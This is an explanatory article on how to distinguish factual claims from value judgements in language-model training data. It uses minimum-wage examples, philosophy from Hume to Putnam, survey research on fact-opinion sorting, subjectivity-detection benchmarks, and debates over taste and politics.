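# Separating facts from value judgements in AI training data, and how to weight each

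## What counts as a fact, what counts as a value judgement, and where a language model learns each

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of human writing, such as news reports, encyclopedias, court rulings, novels and forum arguments. This writing mixes statements of fact with opinions, predictions and one-sided advocacy, often in a single sentence and usually without labels. Separating facts from value judgements in training data means sorting these claims, recording the difference in a form that training can use, and deciding how the finished system should treat each kind. David Hume gave the distinction between facts and values its best-known philosophical formulation in the eighteenth century, and the sociologist Max Weber made it a rule of conduct for social scientists at the start of the twentieth.

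### Two kinds of claim

A factual claim is a statement that evidence or proof could in principle show to be true or false, whether or not anyone has settled it yet. A value judgement is a statement that something is good, bad, right, wrong or beautiful, or that someone ought to do it. Four sentences about pay in the United States cover most of the cases that cause trouble:

- The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour.
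- Raising it to $15 would cost jobs.
- It is unjust to pay full-time workers less than they need to live on.
- The current wage is exploitative.

Anyone can check the sentence about $7.25 against the U.S. Department of Labor's *Minimum Wage* page, which lists that rate as in force since 24 July 2009. According to the page, many states also have their own minimum wage laws, which employers must obey as well.

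The claim that a rise to $15 would cost jobs is also factual, although nobody can look up the answer. It compares what would happen after the rise with what would have happened without it, and to test it an economist would first have to fix the period and the group of workers. In 2021, eight members of the Democratic caucus helped to defeat an amendment for a $15 minimum wage, as Common Dreams recounts in *To End 'New Gilded Age,' House Progressives Unveil Bill* (2026). The bill introduced in April 2026 asks for $25, and the argument about jobs is now about that figure. IBTimes UK, in *Warning Over $25 Minimum Wage Bill*, reports an opponent's estimate of five million fewer jobs and warns readers that the assumptions behind the number are missing. When informed people disagree about a claim like this because the evidence is incomplete or mixed, it is a contested factual claim, not an opinion.

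The sentence about injustice is a value judgement. It depends on a fact, how much a full-time worker needs to live on, but someone who knew the exact amount would still have to decide whether paying less is unjust. "Exploitative" is harder to classify because it both describes and evaluates. Philosophers call such words thick terms.

People often confuse three distinctions when they talk about "facts": factual or evaluative, true or false, and settled or disputed. Whether a claim is factual or evaluative depends on what could settle it. A factual claim can be false, such as "The US federal minimum wage is $9 an hour". Calling that claim "not a fact" can lead listeners to treat it as an opinion. Whether a claim is settled or disputed depends on the state of the argument at a given time. The jobs claim is factual but disputed, while "it is wrong to beat a worker for arriving late" is a value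 judgement that almost nobody disputes.

The easiest of these mistakes to make is treating agreement as fact, which Weber (1904) warned against in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy*. He observed that on many practical questions, such as poor relief or factory inspection, everyone seems to share the goal and disagree only about the means. He thought such goals only appear self-evident, and that they stop appearing so once the debate turns to economic policy in general.

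### Hume on "is" and "ought"

People arguing about the minimum wage move back and forth between factual claims and value judgements. In Book III, Part I of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume observed that moral writers begin with statements about what is and is not the case, then switch without warning to sentences that all contain an "ought". He wrote that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that writers should explain "what seems altogether inconceivable, how this new relation can be a deduction" from the earlier statements.

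Common Dreams reports that the campaign behind the $25 minimum wage bill argues that a single adult in most parts of the country needs about $25 an hour for necessities such as housing, food and healthcare. Even if that is right, and the legal minimum is $7.25, those two facts alone don't imply anything about what Congress ought to do. The conclusion that Congress ought to raise the minimum follows only if someone adds that it is unjust to pay full-time workers less than they need to live on, and that Congress ought to stop such injustice. An opponent can accept both figures, add instead that employers and workers ought to be free to agree on any wage they like, and reach the opposite conclusion without an error of fact or logic.

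Hume had further arguments behind the remark. He suggested examining a wilful murder for the fact that makes it vicious. The observer finds motives, intentions and thoughts, but doesn't find the vice until he turns to his own feeling of disapproval. Hume also argued that because moral convictions move people to act and reason alone does not, moral convictions cannot come from reason alone. This second argument is weaker than its fame suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* points out that it seems to need the premise that a moral judgement moves people without help from any further passion, for which Hume gives no support.

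Facts still matter to value judgements. Hume described a man who wants a fruit because, seeing it from a distance, he wrongly believes it is delicious, and who is also wrong about how to get it. Correcting either belief changes what he does. Similarly, someone who supports a $15 minimum wage and cares about low-paid workers has a reason to drop the policy, while keeping the value, if they learn that it would put many of those workers out of work. Some seemingly moral disagreement about the minimum wage is probably disagreement about its effect on jobs.

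Scholars disagree about how much Hume meant to claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that he stated a thesis of logic, that no evaluative conclusion validly follows from purely factual premises. The philosopher R. M. Hare called this Hume's Law. Others think Hume denied only that strict demonstration can establish morals, which leaves room for probable arguments. Still others think he was explaining how people first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice, which takes feelings as well as reasoning. On this reading, people who already have those ideas may infer particular moral conclusions from facts about how character traits affect people, as Hume often does.

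There are attempted counterexamples to the logical thesis too. John Searle argued that "Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars" entails that Jones ought to pay, because to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. The usual reply is that this follows only for someone who already accepts that people ought to keep their promises, a premise so widely shared that it goes unnoticed. Sorting text requires only the logical thesis, which implies that anyone who argues from facts to an "ought" has relied on another value judgement, stated or not. The thesis leaves open whether value judgements can be true and whether some are better than others.

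### What each stage of training does with the four sentences

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, which comes first, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, commonly questions paired with the answers the developers want. A separate model, the reward model, learns to score answers, usually from comparisons in which people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model or an automatic check scores each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

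Pretraining applies one objective to all four wage sentences. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure penalises it by

loss = −log p(the token that actually came next, given the text so far).

Suppose one training text says "The US federal minimum wage is $7.25" and a union leaflet says "The current wage is exploitative". If the model gives "7.25" and "exploitative" each a probability of 0.9, and we treat each as one token, its loss on each is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, not on whether the statement is true or supported by evidence. If 80 of every 100 texts continue a passage one way and 20 another, the model minimises its average loss by predicting 0.8 and 0.2, whether the 20 writers have the wage rate wrong or hold different moral views.

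The model does learn something about the difference, as two reports on the $25 minimum wage bill show. Both Common Dreams and Fox News, in *$25 an hour?*, state that the federal minimum has been $7.25 since 2009. Common Dreams quotes one of the bill's sponsors, who calls this "unacceptable", while Fox News quotes a critic from the conservative Employment Policies Institute, who calls the $25 mandate "reckless" and a possible "job killer". A model that has to predict both articles benefits from learning the figure, which appears in each, and which sort of article carries which verdict.

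So pretraining teaches a model a good deal about values, in the form of facts about who holds them. The claim that supporters of the bill find the wage unacceptable is factual, and it can be true whether or not the wage is unacceptable. *Atomist or Holist?* (Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli, 2023), an essay on ethical quarrels among data scientists, mentions neural networks that predict how people will judge acts new to the system, for instance that they will find it rude to mow the lawn late at night. But predicting what people will condemn does not settle what the finished system should condemn without attributing the judgement to anyone, which developers determine later, on purpose or by accident.

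A language model can learn both facts and value judgements during fine-tuning. If a training example answers "What is the federal minimum wage?" with "$7.25 an hour", the model learns a fact and also a habit of answering plainly. If an example asks "Is the minimum wage unjust?", the model learns a stance from the reply, whether that reply is "yes", a refusal or an account of what each side believes. The developers made a value judgement when they chose among those replies, even if every sentence in the chosen one is factual.

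With the reward model the two kinds of claim run together most completely. In the common design, the model gives each answer a single number r, and training fits those numbers so that

P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two readers might compare answer A, which gives the wage correctly and calls it shameful, with answer B, which wrongly gives $7.50 and makes no comment. One might pick A because its figure is right, and the other because she also finds the wage shameful, without checking the figure. The data record the same choice for both readers, so r(A) rises by the same amount.

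Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards whatever the score measures. The distinction between facts and value judgements matters in practice here, because an automatic check needs an answer to check against. A developer can write one for the wage rate. The claim about jobs has a true answer, but nobody has it available. There is no agreed procedure for producing an answer for the claim about injustice, so the score has to come from somebody's judgement or a model of it.

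### Why keep them apart, and whether anyone can

People want to separate facts from value judgements for two reasons, accuracy and fairness between outlooks. Anyone who asks for the federal minimum wage should be told it is $7.25, whatever their politics, and "some say $7.25" would be a bad answer. But a system that called the wage unjust as flatly as it states the rate would be taking a side on behalf of everyone who uses it. A developer who applies a single policy to both kinds of claim will therefore get one of them wrong.

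Weber wanted something similar of professors. In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, as Greene and colleagues recount, he said science should find the best means to given ends and leave the choice of ends to philosophy or religion. One of his reasons was that students have to sit in silence while the professor talks, and no critic is present to answer him.

His earlier essay on objectivity is more exact about what science can still do. Weber wrote it when he and two colleagues became editors of a journal that both reported social facts and criticised legislation, and he had to explain how a scientific journal could criticise legislation. He answered that research can establish whether a proposed means will achieve an end, what side effects it will have, and what other things people value would be lost. It can also identify the ultimate standards behind a policy and test whether they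 are consistent. An economist could estimate how many workers a $15 minimum wage would help and how many it would put out of work, and could show an advocate that two of her aims conflict, but the advocate would still have to choose between them.

Weber also warned that the middle course is not truer "even by a hair's breadth" than the party ideals of the extreme left or right, which designers of "balanced" systems may find uncomfortable. A minimum wage of $16, for example, gains no scientific standing from being about halfway between the present rate and the proposed one. Weber admitted that scholars' values had crept into their arguments, even into simple judgements of cause and effect, and he held that values will always guide what researchers choose to study.

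Greene and colleagues find the same dispute in data science, between two camps they call atomists and holists. Atomists believe that facts are and should be separate from values. They want technical people to establish the facts and policy-makers to decide how to act on them. They fear that letting values into research will lead to wishful thinking or dogma, and cite Soviet science and the trial of Galileo as warnings. Holists believe that facts and values inform each other and cannot be separated. They doubt that there is one absolute view of reality, and they fear an unaccountable technocracy that claims to be neutral.

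The essay gives somewhat more support to the holists. Atomism owes much to the logical positivists, who took "X is good" to mean little more than "hurrah for X", and whose programme philosophers of science had abandoned as early as the 1960s. Greene and colleagues report that most philosophers today accept that facts and values do not separate so cleanly. Atomists can still point to a difference in how far experts agree. Nearly all data scientists accept that they cannot minimise a model's bias and its variance at the same time, while presumably fewer would accept that accuracy matters more than interpretability. This difference is suggestive, but agreement is as poor a test of factual status here as it was in the wage examples.

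The essay is a conceptual sketch rather than a survey, so it cannot show how many data scientists belong to either camp. It also addressed a different dispute, over the ethics statements that AI conferences had begun to ask authors for, which limits how far the holist case applies to training data. Even if values decide which questions a researcher asks and which results she thinks worth having (Weber granted most of this), the federal minimum wage is still $7.25, and a holist and an atomist would check that figure in the same place. The holist objection is stronger when applied to the words people use to report facts, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam did. Even the two news reports differ slightly in their wording. Fox News says the wage "has sat" at $7.25 since 2009, while Common Dreams says it has "remained frozen", which may already suggest to a reader that it should be raised.

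## How to sort a claim as factual or evaluative

Most readers can sort three of the four minimum-wage sentences without a procedure. "The current wage is exploitative" is harder, and so are many sentences in news reports, because journalists and campaigners combine several claims in one sentence. If two people follow a written procedure and disagree, they can at least find the step where their answers first differ, though the hard cases will remain.

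### The procedure

1. Split the sentence into single claims, so that someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest.
2. For each claim, ask what observation or proof would settle it.
3. Ask whether two people who agreed on all of that evidence, and who used the words in the same sense, could still disagree without either of them making an error of fact or logic.
4. Assign the claim to a class.

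The sentence "Congress has shamefully left the minimum wage at $7.25, which keeps thousands of families poor" makes three claims. Two are factual, because whether Congress has left the wage alone can be checked in the statute, and an economist could study whether the low wage keeps those families poor. The third claim, that Congress ought to be ashamed, is evaluative, and neither the statute nor the study could settle it. A single label for the whole sentence would be wrong for at least one of these claims.

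Reported speech also needs separate labels for the claim that someone said something and for what they said. In "The senator called the wage a disgrace", a recording would settle the attributed claim that the senator said this, but not the value judgement that the wage is a disgrace.

Asking what would settle a claim often shows that the claim is incomplete. The claim about jobs, for example, is missing a time period and a group of workers. The sorter should fill in such gaps with the most natural reading and write that reading down, since a different one can change how the claim is classified.

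The third step includes the words "without an error of fact or logic" because otherwise stubborn disagreement would make every claim count as an opinion. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat may go on believing it after seeing every photograph. Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, may object that a person who sees nothing wrong with slavery is making an error too. Many of them can still accept the test, because it depends only on whether observation or proof would expose the error.

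### Why two classes are too few

*Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (Pew Research Center, 2018) reports a survey that asked 5,035 US adults to sort twelve statements as factual or opinion. The researchers themselves could classify only ten, and called the other two "borderline". One was that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism in the US, and the other was that voter fraud has undermined US election results. Pew explains that evidence bears on both, but that the first is a prediction about a policy whose results nobody knows yet and the second is worded too vaguely to test.

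Part of the trouble comes from the definition of an opinion that respondents saw. It combined two conditions, that a statement rests on somebody's values and beliefs and that nobody can definitively prove or disprove it. A forecast of next year's unemployment rate meets the second condition today without expressing any value. With six classes, a sorter can separate uncertainty from evaluation.

| Class | What puts a claim there | Example |
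|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Evidence or proof already decides it, and informed people accept the result | The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour |
| Contested factual claim | Evidence bears on it, but is so incomplete or mixed that informed people disagree | Raising it to $15 would cost jobs |
| Prediction | An observation at some later date will decide it | The federal minimum will still be $7.25 on 1 January 2030 |
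| Matter of definition | People disagree only because they use a word differently | Thirty-two hours a week is full-time work |
| Value judgement | People who agree on the evidence and the meanings can still disagree without error | It is unjust to pay full-time workers less than they need to live on |
| Untestable claim | Nothing anyone could observe or prove would count for or against it, and it evaluates nothing | The world began five minutes ago, complete with records and memories of an earlier past |

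A false claim such as "The federal minimum wage is $9" belongs with the settled claims, labelled "false", because the evidence that establishes the actual wage also shows that this claim is wrong.

Readers can check a prediction by waiting, but a contested factual claim needs more research, which may never be conclusive. Pew's statement about scrutiny of Muslim Americans is better classed as a contested factual claim than as a prediction, because waiting won't settle it if no government ever tries the policy. Pew's statement about voter fraud should go back to the first step, because it could mean either that fraud changed who won an election or that it made voters trust the results less. A researcher could investigate either claim.

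The untestable class is the easiest to overuse. The claim "If Congress had never set a minimum wage, more Americans would be poor today" is very hard to test, but wage records and comparisons between states provide evidence about it, so it is a contested factual claim.

### The four wage sentences

Once the sorter adds a date, "The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour" is a single claim, which the sorter can confirm as a settled fact on the Department of Labor's page.

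"Raising it to $15 would cost jobs" takes more work to sort, but it is a factual claim, though a contested one. One natural reading is that fewer low-paid workers would have jobs a few years after the rise than if Congress had left the wage alone. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so economists have to estimate one of them from earlier rises or from places that raised their wages at different times. If two people agreed on a complete and accurate estimate, they would no longer disagree about jobs, although they might still disagree about whether the loss was worth it.

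The sentence about injustice fails the third step because people who agree on every figure can still disagree about it, so it is a value judgement. It also depends on a definition, since people disagree about what a worker "needs", such as a car, a phone or savings. A careful sorter would note this separately.

At the first step, one would naturally split the remaining claim, "The current wage is exploitative", into a description (perhaps that employers use workers' lack of alternatives to pay them very little) and a judgement that this is wrong. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether the word "exploitative" can be split this way.

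### Thick terms

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) for concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage. Facts guide how people apply these concepts, so someone who calls an act brutal can be plainly mistaken about what happened. Applying one also usually gives people a reason to do something, or at least to praise or blame. Thin words such as "good" and "wrong" give reasons too, but convey very little about what the thing is like.

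Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that facts and values are entangled in words like "cruel", so statements can't all be divided into two exclusive kinds. If a parent asks what sort of person her child's teacher is and hears "He is very cruel", the answer criticises him as a teacher and as a man, and nobody has to add that cruelty is bad. A historian can use the same word mainly to explain events, as when she writes that a regime's cruelty provoked rebellions. Putnam accepted that distinguishing ethical judgements from other kinds is useful in some contexts, but he objected to treating the distinction as an absolute division between two realms.

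R. M. Hare and others argued that a thick term has two components, a description and an attitude, joined by habit. "Exploitative" would then mean something like "pays less than the worker needs to live on", together with disapproval. This explains how an employer and a union organiser can agree about every payslip and still disagree about whether the pay is exploitative. It would also make training data much easier to sort, because annotators could label the description as factual and the disapproval as a value judgement.

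This reply is hard to defend once someone tries to write the description down. Putnam considered the suggestion that the descriptive part of "cruel" is "causing deep suffering". But before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel, and someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to stop their talent from developing may be very cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. "Exploitative" raises a similar problem. The owner of a failing family shop may pay the one assistant less than she needs to live on while taking home even less, and few people would call that exploitation. Yet a manager may exploit a boxer who earns millions. The obvious fix is to say that the employer takes *unfair* advantage, but this puts a value judgement back into the part that was supposed to be pure description.

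Williams and John McDowell drew a stronger conclusion from cases like these. If the acts that people call cruel share only what makes them worth condemning in that particular way, an outsider who didn't understand why people condemn them could not work out which new cases the word covers.

This doesn't refute the two-component view. People also struggle to define "chair", and nobody concludes that the word is partly evaluative. In 2009, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed a looser analysis, in which applying a thick term to something means that it is good or bad because of some unnamed feature of a roughly specified type. "Exploitative" would mean "wrong because of something about how one side uses the other's weakness". This keeps description and evaluation distinct in theory, but someone has to evaluate to know which cases fit, so a sorter can't separate out a factual claim that stands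 on its own.

Thick words, such as "exploitative", both describe and evaluate. A practical rule is to class a sentence containing one as a value judgement and separately record any narrower factual claim that the text supports, such as "the company deducted the cost of uniforms from its workers' pay". The narrower claim needn't capture everything that "exploitative" means, but it must be something that evidence could settle. An exception is worth making where a law has set the criteria for a word. A court can decide on evidence whether an employer committed "wage theft" under a particular statute, whatever the judge feels about the employer.

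### How much evidence settles a claim

Values also enter when someone decides that the evidence for a claim is good enough, even if the claim contains no thick terms. Richard Rudner made this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. To use Rudner's examples, people rightly demand far more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk.

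It applies directly to the line between settled facts and contested factual claims. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence. Let a be the cost of calling it settled if it is false, and b the cost of leaving it marked as contested if it is true. If correct labels cost nothing, calling the claim settled has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × a < p × b, which is the same as p > a / (a + b).

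If wrongly calling a claim settled is as bad as wrongly calling it open, a probability above 0.5 is enough to call it settled. If wrongly calling it settled is nineteen times worse, the probability must be above 0.95. Suppose the evidence made it 80% likely that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate jobs. A restaurant chain and a trade union could agree on that probability but disagree about which mistake would do more harm, and so disagree about whether to teach a language model that the question is settled.

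The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report the probability and let others act on it. This is good advice for training data, where "80% likely" gives a model more information than "settled" or "contested". But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has still accepted the claim that the probability is 0.8.

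Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that value judgements can enter the data before anyone calculates a probability. In one study she discussed, of rats exposed to dioxin, pathologists who examined the same liver slides at different times counted different numbers of tumours. Somebody had to decide how to classify the borderline slides. Counting them as tumours risks needless regulation, and leaving them out risks cancers that regulation could have prevented. An economist makes a similar choice when she decides whether a worker whose hours were cut from forty to ten has lost a job.

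Douglas later limited the argument by saying that values may legitimately affect how much evidence a researcher demands, but must not replace evidence. Hoping that higher wages don't eliminate jobs is no reason to believe they don't. The jobs claim therefore stays factual however much evidence anyone demands, but the point at which a sorter stops calling it contested depends on values. A developer can at least choose that point openly, by writing down the threshold and the harms considered in setting it.

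### How well people sort

Pew Research Center's survey is the best-known attempt to measure whether ordinary readers can tell factual statements from opinions. Although the instructions told respondents to ignore whether they thought a statement was accurate or agreed with it, only 26% recognised all five factual statements as factual, and 35% recognised all five opinions. Majorities got at least three right in each set, 72% for the factual statements and 78% for the opinions, but a respondent guessing at random would do that half the time.

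Respondents did best with "Abortion should be legal in most cases", which 80% called an opinion, and worst with "Immigrants who are in the U.S. illegally have some rights under the Constitution", which only 54% called factual. Among people with high political awareness, 36% correctly identified all five factual statements, compared with 17% of those with low awareness.

Supporters of both parties were more likely to call a statement factual when it suited their side. Pew found that 89% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans classed "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as factual. For the opinion that a $15 federal minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy", 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans wrongly called it factual. People who mistook a factual statement for an opinion mostly disagreed with it, which suggests that many use "that's an opinion" to mean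 "I don't believe it".

The wage statement is harder to classify than Pew's scoring implies. The word "essential" makes a causal claim, that the economy will not be healthy unless the wage rises. But "health" covers growth, jobs, prices and perhaps equality, and ranking these is a value judgement. A respondent who noticed the causal claim had some reason to answer "factual". This can't explain the gap between the parties, though, unless Democrats were much more likely to read the statement that way.

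A year later, political scientists Matthew Mettler and Jeffery Mondak put ten of Pew's statements and two new ones to 2,500 Americans. In *Fact-opinion differentiation* (2024), they took a harsher view of Pew's average of 69.3% correct, since guessing alone would produce 50%. Respondents in their own survey averaged 64.6% on the ten shared statements and 59.9% on all twelve, and 45.7% did no better than chance.

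They also divided each person's result into three shares. Accuracy was the number of right answers minus wrong ones, divided by twelve, or zero for anyone with six or fewer right. Partisan error measured how far the person called statements favoring their own party facts and statements favoring the other party opinions. The remainder was error with no partisan pattern. The averages were 26.9% accuracy, 28.5% partisan error and 44.6% other error. The first two averages somewhat overstate respondents' consistency, since a person who guessed throughout would average about 11% on each.

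Education, cognitive ability and knowledge of civics and current events were each associated with better sorting, mainly because better-informed people made fewer random mistakes. Partisan error hardly varied with these traits, but it rose with affective polarisation, which Mettler and Mondak measured as the gap between how warmly people felt about leading politicians of their own party and of the other. This effect was stronger among Republicans, and polarisation also reduced accuracy only among them. Neither survey can show how many partisan answers came from honest confusion and how many were expressions of party loyalty.

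One of the two new statements was "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old", which is a factual claim, though a false one. Only 26% called it a statement of fact, the worst result on the list. Mettler and Mondak suspect that people thought something like "that's wrong, but they're entitled to their opinion". Europeans, like Americans, find the task hard. In *That's just, like, your opinion*, Goldberg and Marquart (2024) asked people in ten European countries to sort six statements about the European Union and found that they had considerable difficulty with both kinds.

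Partisan errors are a bigger worry for training data than random ones. If a developer asks five people to label each claim and takes the majority label, random errors largely cancel out, but partisan errors do so only if the labellers are politically mixed. Hiring better-educated labellers would apparently do little to reduce partisan errors.

### How well machines sort

Software for this job mostly grew out of fact-checking and was built for a slightly different task. From 2023 to 2025, CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking systems, included a contest in which programs labelled sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (Antici, Galassi and colleagues, 2024) gives the rules that human annotators followed. A sentence is subjective if it expresses the author's own opinion, uses sarcasm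 or irony, exhorts the reader, belittles someone, or uses rhetorical figures that convey the author's view. Quoted opinions count as objective because the journalist is only reporting them. The author's stated feelings also count as objective, because the author is the best authority on them.

Seven annotators applied the rules to 1,049 sentences from 23 articles. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.51 at first and 0.83 after pairs of annotators discussed the doubtful cases. In a pilot study, annotators who could see the surrounding article agreed less (0.38) than those who saw each sentence alone (0.53), possibly because an opinionated article made its ambiguous sentences look opinionated too. The team therefore had the annotators label sentences in isolation.

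The 2025 contest covered nine languages and more than 14,000 sentences. Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity in News*, report macro-averaged F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of sentences given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of sentences deserving a label that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

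The macro average is the mean of the F1 scores for "subjective" and "objective", so a program can't score well by always choosing the more common label. Eight of the languages had their own test sets.

| Language | Best macro F1 | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Romanian | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Italian | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| English | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Polish | 0.69 | one annotator |
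| Arabic | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | one annotator |
| Greek | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The agreement figures come from different statistics, so small differences between them mean little. But they are all low, which limits what a good score can mean. A program that scores 0.81 in Romanian has learned to match labels on which two native speakers agreed only a little better than chance. Most teams fine-tuned fairly small language models such as BERT, so the scores aren't much of a guide to what the largest current models could do. The series has also stopped for now. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) lists three tasks for that year, none of them on subjectivity.

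A classifier that matched the labels perfectly would still not separate factual claims from value judgements, because the labels record whether a sentence shows its author's own viewpoint. "I think the Earth is round" is worded as a personal opinion but states a settled fact. "Taxation is theft" has the same grammar as "copper is a metal", but people who agree on what the state takes, from whom and under what law can still disagree about it, because it uses a legal word to make a moral accusation. A human annotator would probably recognise it as opinion, but a program that relies on telltale words could easily miss it. When Antici and colleagues compared their annotators' labels with those from a word-list tool, agreement was −0.21, worse than chance.

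Under the contest's rules, some factual claims count as subjective and some value judgements count as objective. *On the Definition of Prescriptive Annotation Guidelines for Language-Agnostic Subjectivity Detection* (Ruggeri, Antici and colleagues, 2023) treats speculation as a sign of subjectivity and gives the example that Putin "will hope to sow uncertainty" among policymakers. That is a claim about Putin's intentions, which evidence could support or undermine. Meanwhile, annotators give the label "objective" to a quotation that calls someone "an extremely violent man who has no place in society".

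Labelling sentences as subjective or objective is reasonable for fact-checkers, who want to know which sentences they can check as they stand and which they must first rewrite to extract the factual claim. But because subjective sentences can contain factual claims, someone who used the same labels to filter training data would throw those claims away. The filter would also keep a sentence from the 2025 Ukrainian data in which Donald Trump says that Europe has a big problem with immigration, because annotators marked it as objective. Pew classed a very similar statement about illegal immigration in the United States as an opinion.

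## Why artistic, political and religious views are treated as subjective

People often call views about art, politics and religion "subjective", usually meaning that nobody is entitled to correct anybody else's. Developers of language models act on a similar idea when they train a model to state the federal minimum wage as a fact but to describe several positions on euthanasia. However, the three domains involve different kinds of disagreement. Two people can disagree about a painting without either being mistaken. People who disagree about a minimum wage often disagree about facts as well as values. Believers and atheists disagree about whether God exists, which has a true answer, but they share no method for finding it. All three domains also contain many ordinary facts, which developers will lose if they treat a whole domain as opinion.

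### Art

Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse was a better artist than Picasso and Felicity thinks Picasso was better, though both know the work well and have thought about it carefully. He thinks most people assume that such disagreements exist. When two people differ over how many others are in the room, we assume that someone has miscounted and should count again, but we don't assume that anyone is mistaken when they differ over whether sardines are tasty.

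A short argument seems to rule out a disagreement in which neither person is mistaken. If Matisse was better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he wasn't, Olivia does. So if believing something untrue is always a mistake, one of them has made a mistake, even if nobody can tell which. The argument uses no premise about painting, so it applies equally to a disagreement about whether sardines taste good.

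One way to escape it is to say that Olivia and Felicity are only reporting their own preferences. A developer could then replace "Matisse is better" with "Olivia prefers Matisse" without losing anything. But both reports can be true together, so on this view the two women don't disagree, though they probably think they do.

Realists about taste accept the argument and say that one of the two holds a false belief, although neither was careless. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends a version of this view for at least some cases, and Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that faultless disagreement about taste is compatible with realism. Kölbel finds such positions puzzling. If Felicity had all the relevant evidence and reasoned perfectly, it is unclear how she arrived at a falsehood, and if the evidence was insufficient,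 she should have withheld judgement. He prefers a relativist answer, on which the same claim can be true from Olivia's perspective and untrue from Felicity's, and each is mistaken only if she believes something untrue from her own perspective.

A developer doesn't need to wait for philosophers to settle this, because none of these theories provides a procedure for finding out who was the better artist.

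Opinions about art can be subjective without being equally good. David Hume argued in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) that some people are better judges than others. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste some wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume thought that good critics similarly notice what others miss, and that they have good sense, delicate feeling, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. For him, the joint verdict of such critics was the standard of taste, and whether a particular person had these qualities was a question of fact.

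Hume thought that anyone who ranked the translator John Ogilby with Milton was as wrong as someone who thought a molehill as high as a mountain. He said the same about ranking John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison, though later readers have mostly disagreed with him. But he also accepted that some differences in taste come from age and temperament and are blameless, such as preferring Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. This brings him fairly close to Kölbel, who claims only that some disagreements about taste are faultless. Someone who prefers one film star's looks to another's because he has forgotten what the second looked like, for instance, has made a mistake.

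Much of what people write about art is factual, including a painting's date, materials, price and reception. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius announced that a newly discovered *Supper at Emmaus* was perhaps Vermeer's masterpiece. The forger Han van Meegeren had painted it, as he later confessed and chemical tests confirmed. Bredius was wrong about who painted the picture, regardless of anyone's taste, but people can still argue about whether he was wrong to admire it.

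### Politics

Political positions usually join factual claims to a weighting of values. In 2021 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 by 2025 would lift 0.9 million people out of poverty and reduce employment by 1.4 million. Suppose two voters accept both figures and care about nothing else. Let w be the number of lost jobs that a voter would accept for each person lifted out of poverty. She supports the rise if

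0.9 × w > 1.4, or roughly w > 1.56.

A voter with w = 2 supports it and a voter with w = 1 opposes it, though neither has made an error of fact or logic. If better research put the job losses at 0.5 million, the second voter would support it too, without changing her values. Real positions involve many more effects, and most people never put numbers on them, but the structure is similar. Someone who calls a political view "just an opinion" is therefore usually only half right, because the view depends on facts as well as values.

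In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls listed six "burdens of judgment" to explain why reasonable people continue to disagree on such questions. The evidence can be complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may still weigh them differently. Political and moral concepts are vague in borderline cases, as "full-time work" is. People's life experience shapes how they assess evidence and values, so a shop owner and a cleaner may honestly read the same study differently. Different kinds of considerations often support opposite sides, making an overall assessment difficult. Finally, no set of institutions can make room for every value, so any society has to choose among them.

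Rawls noted that the first four burdens also affect purely theoretical reasoning, so they can explain why economists disagree about jobs without showing that the question has no answer. He also denied that the burdens lead to scepticism. He concluded that because reasonable people will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life, it is unreasonable for some of them to use the state to impose their view on the rest.

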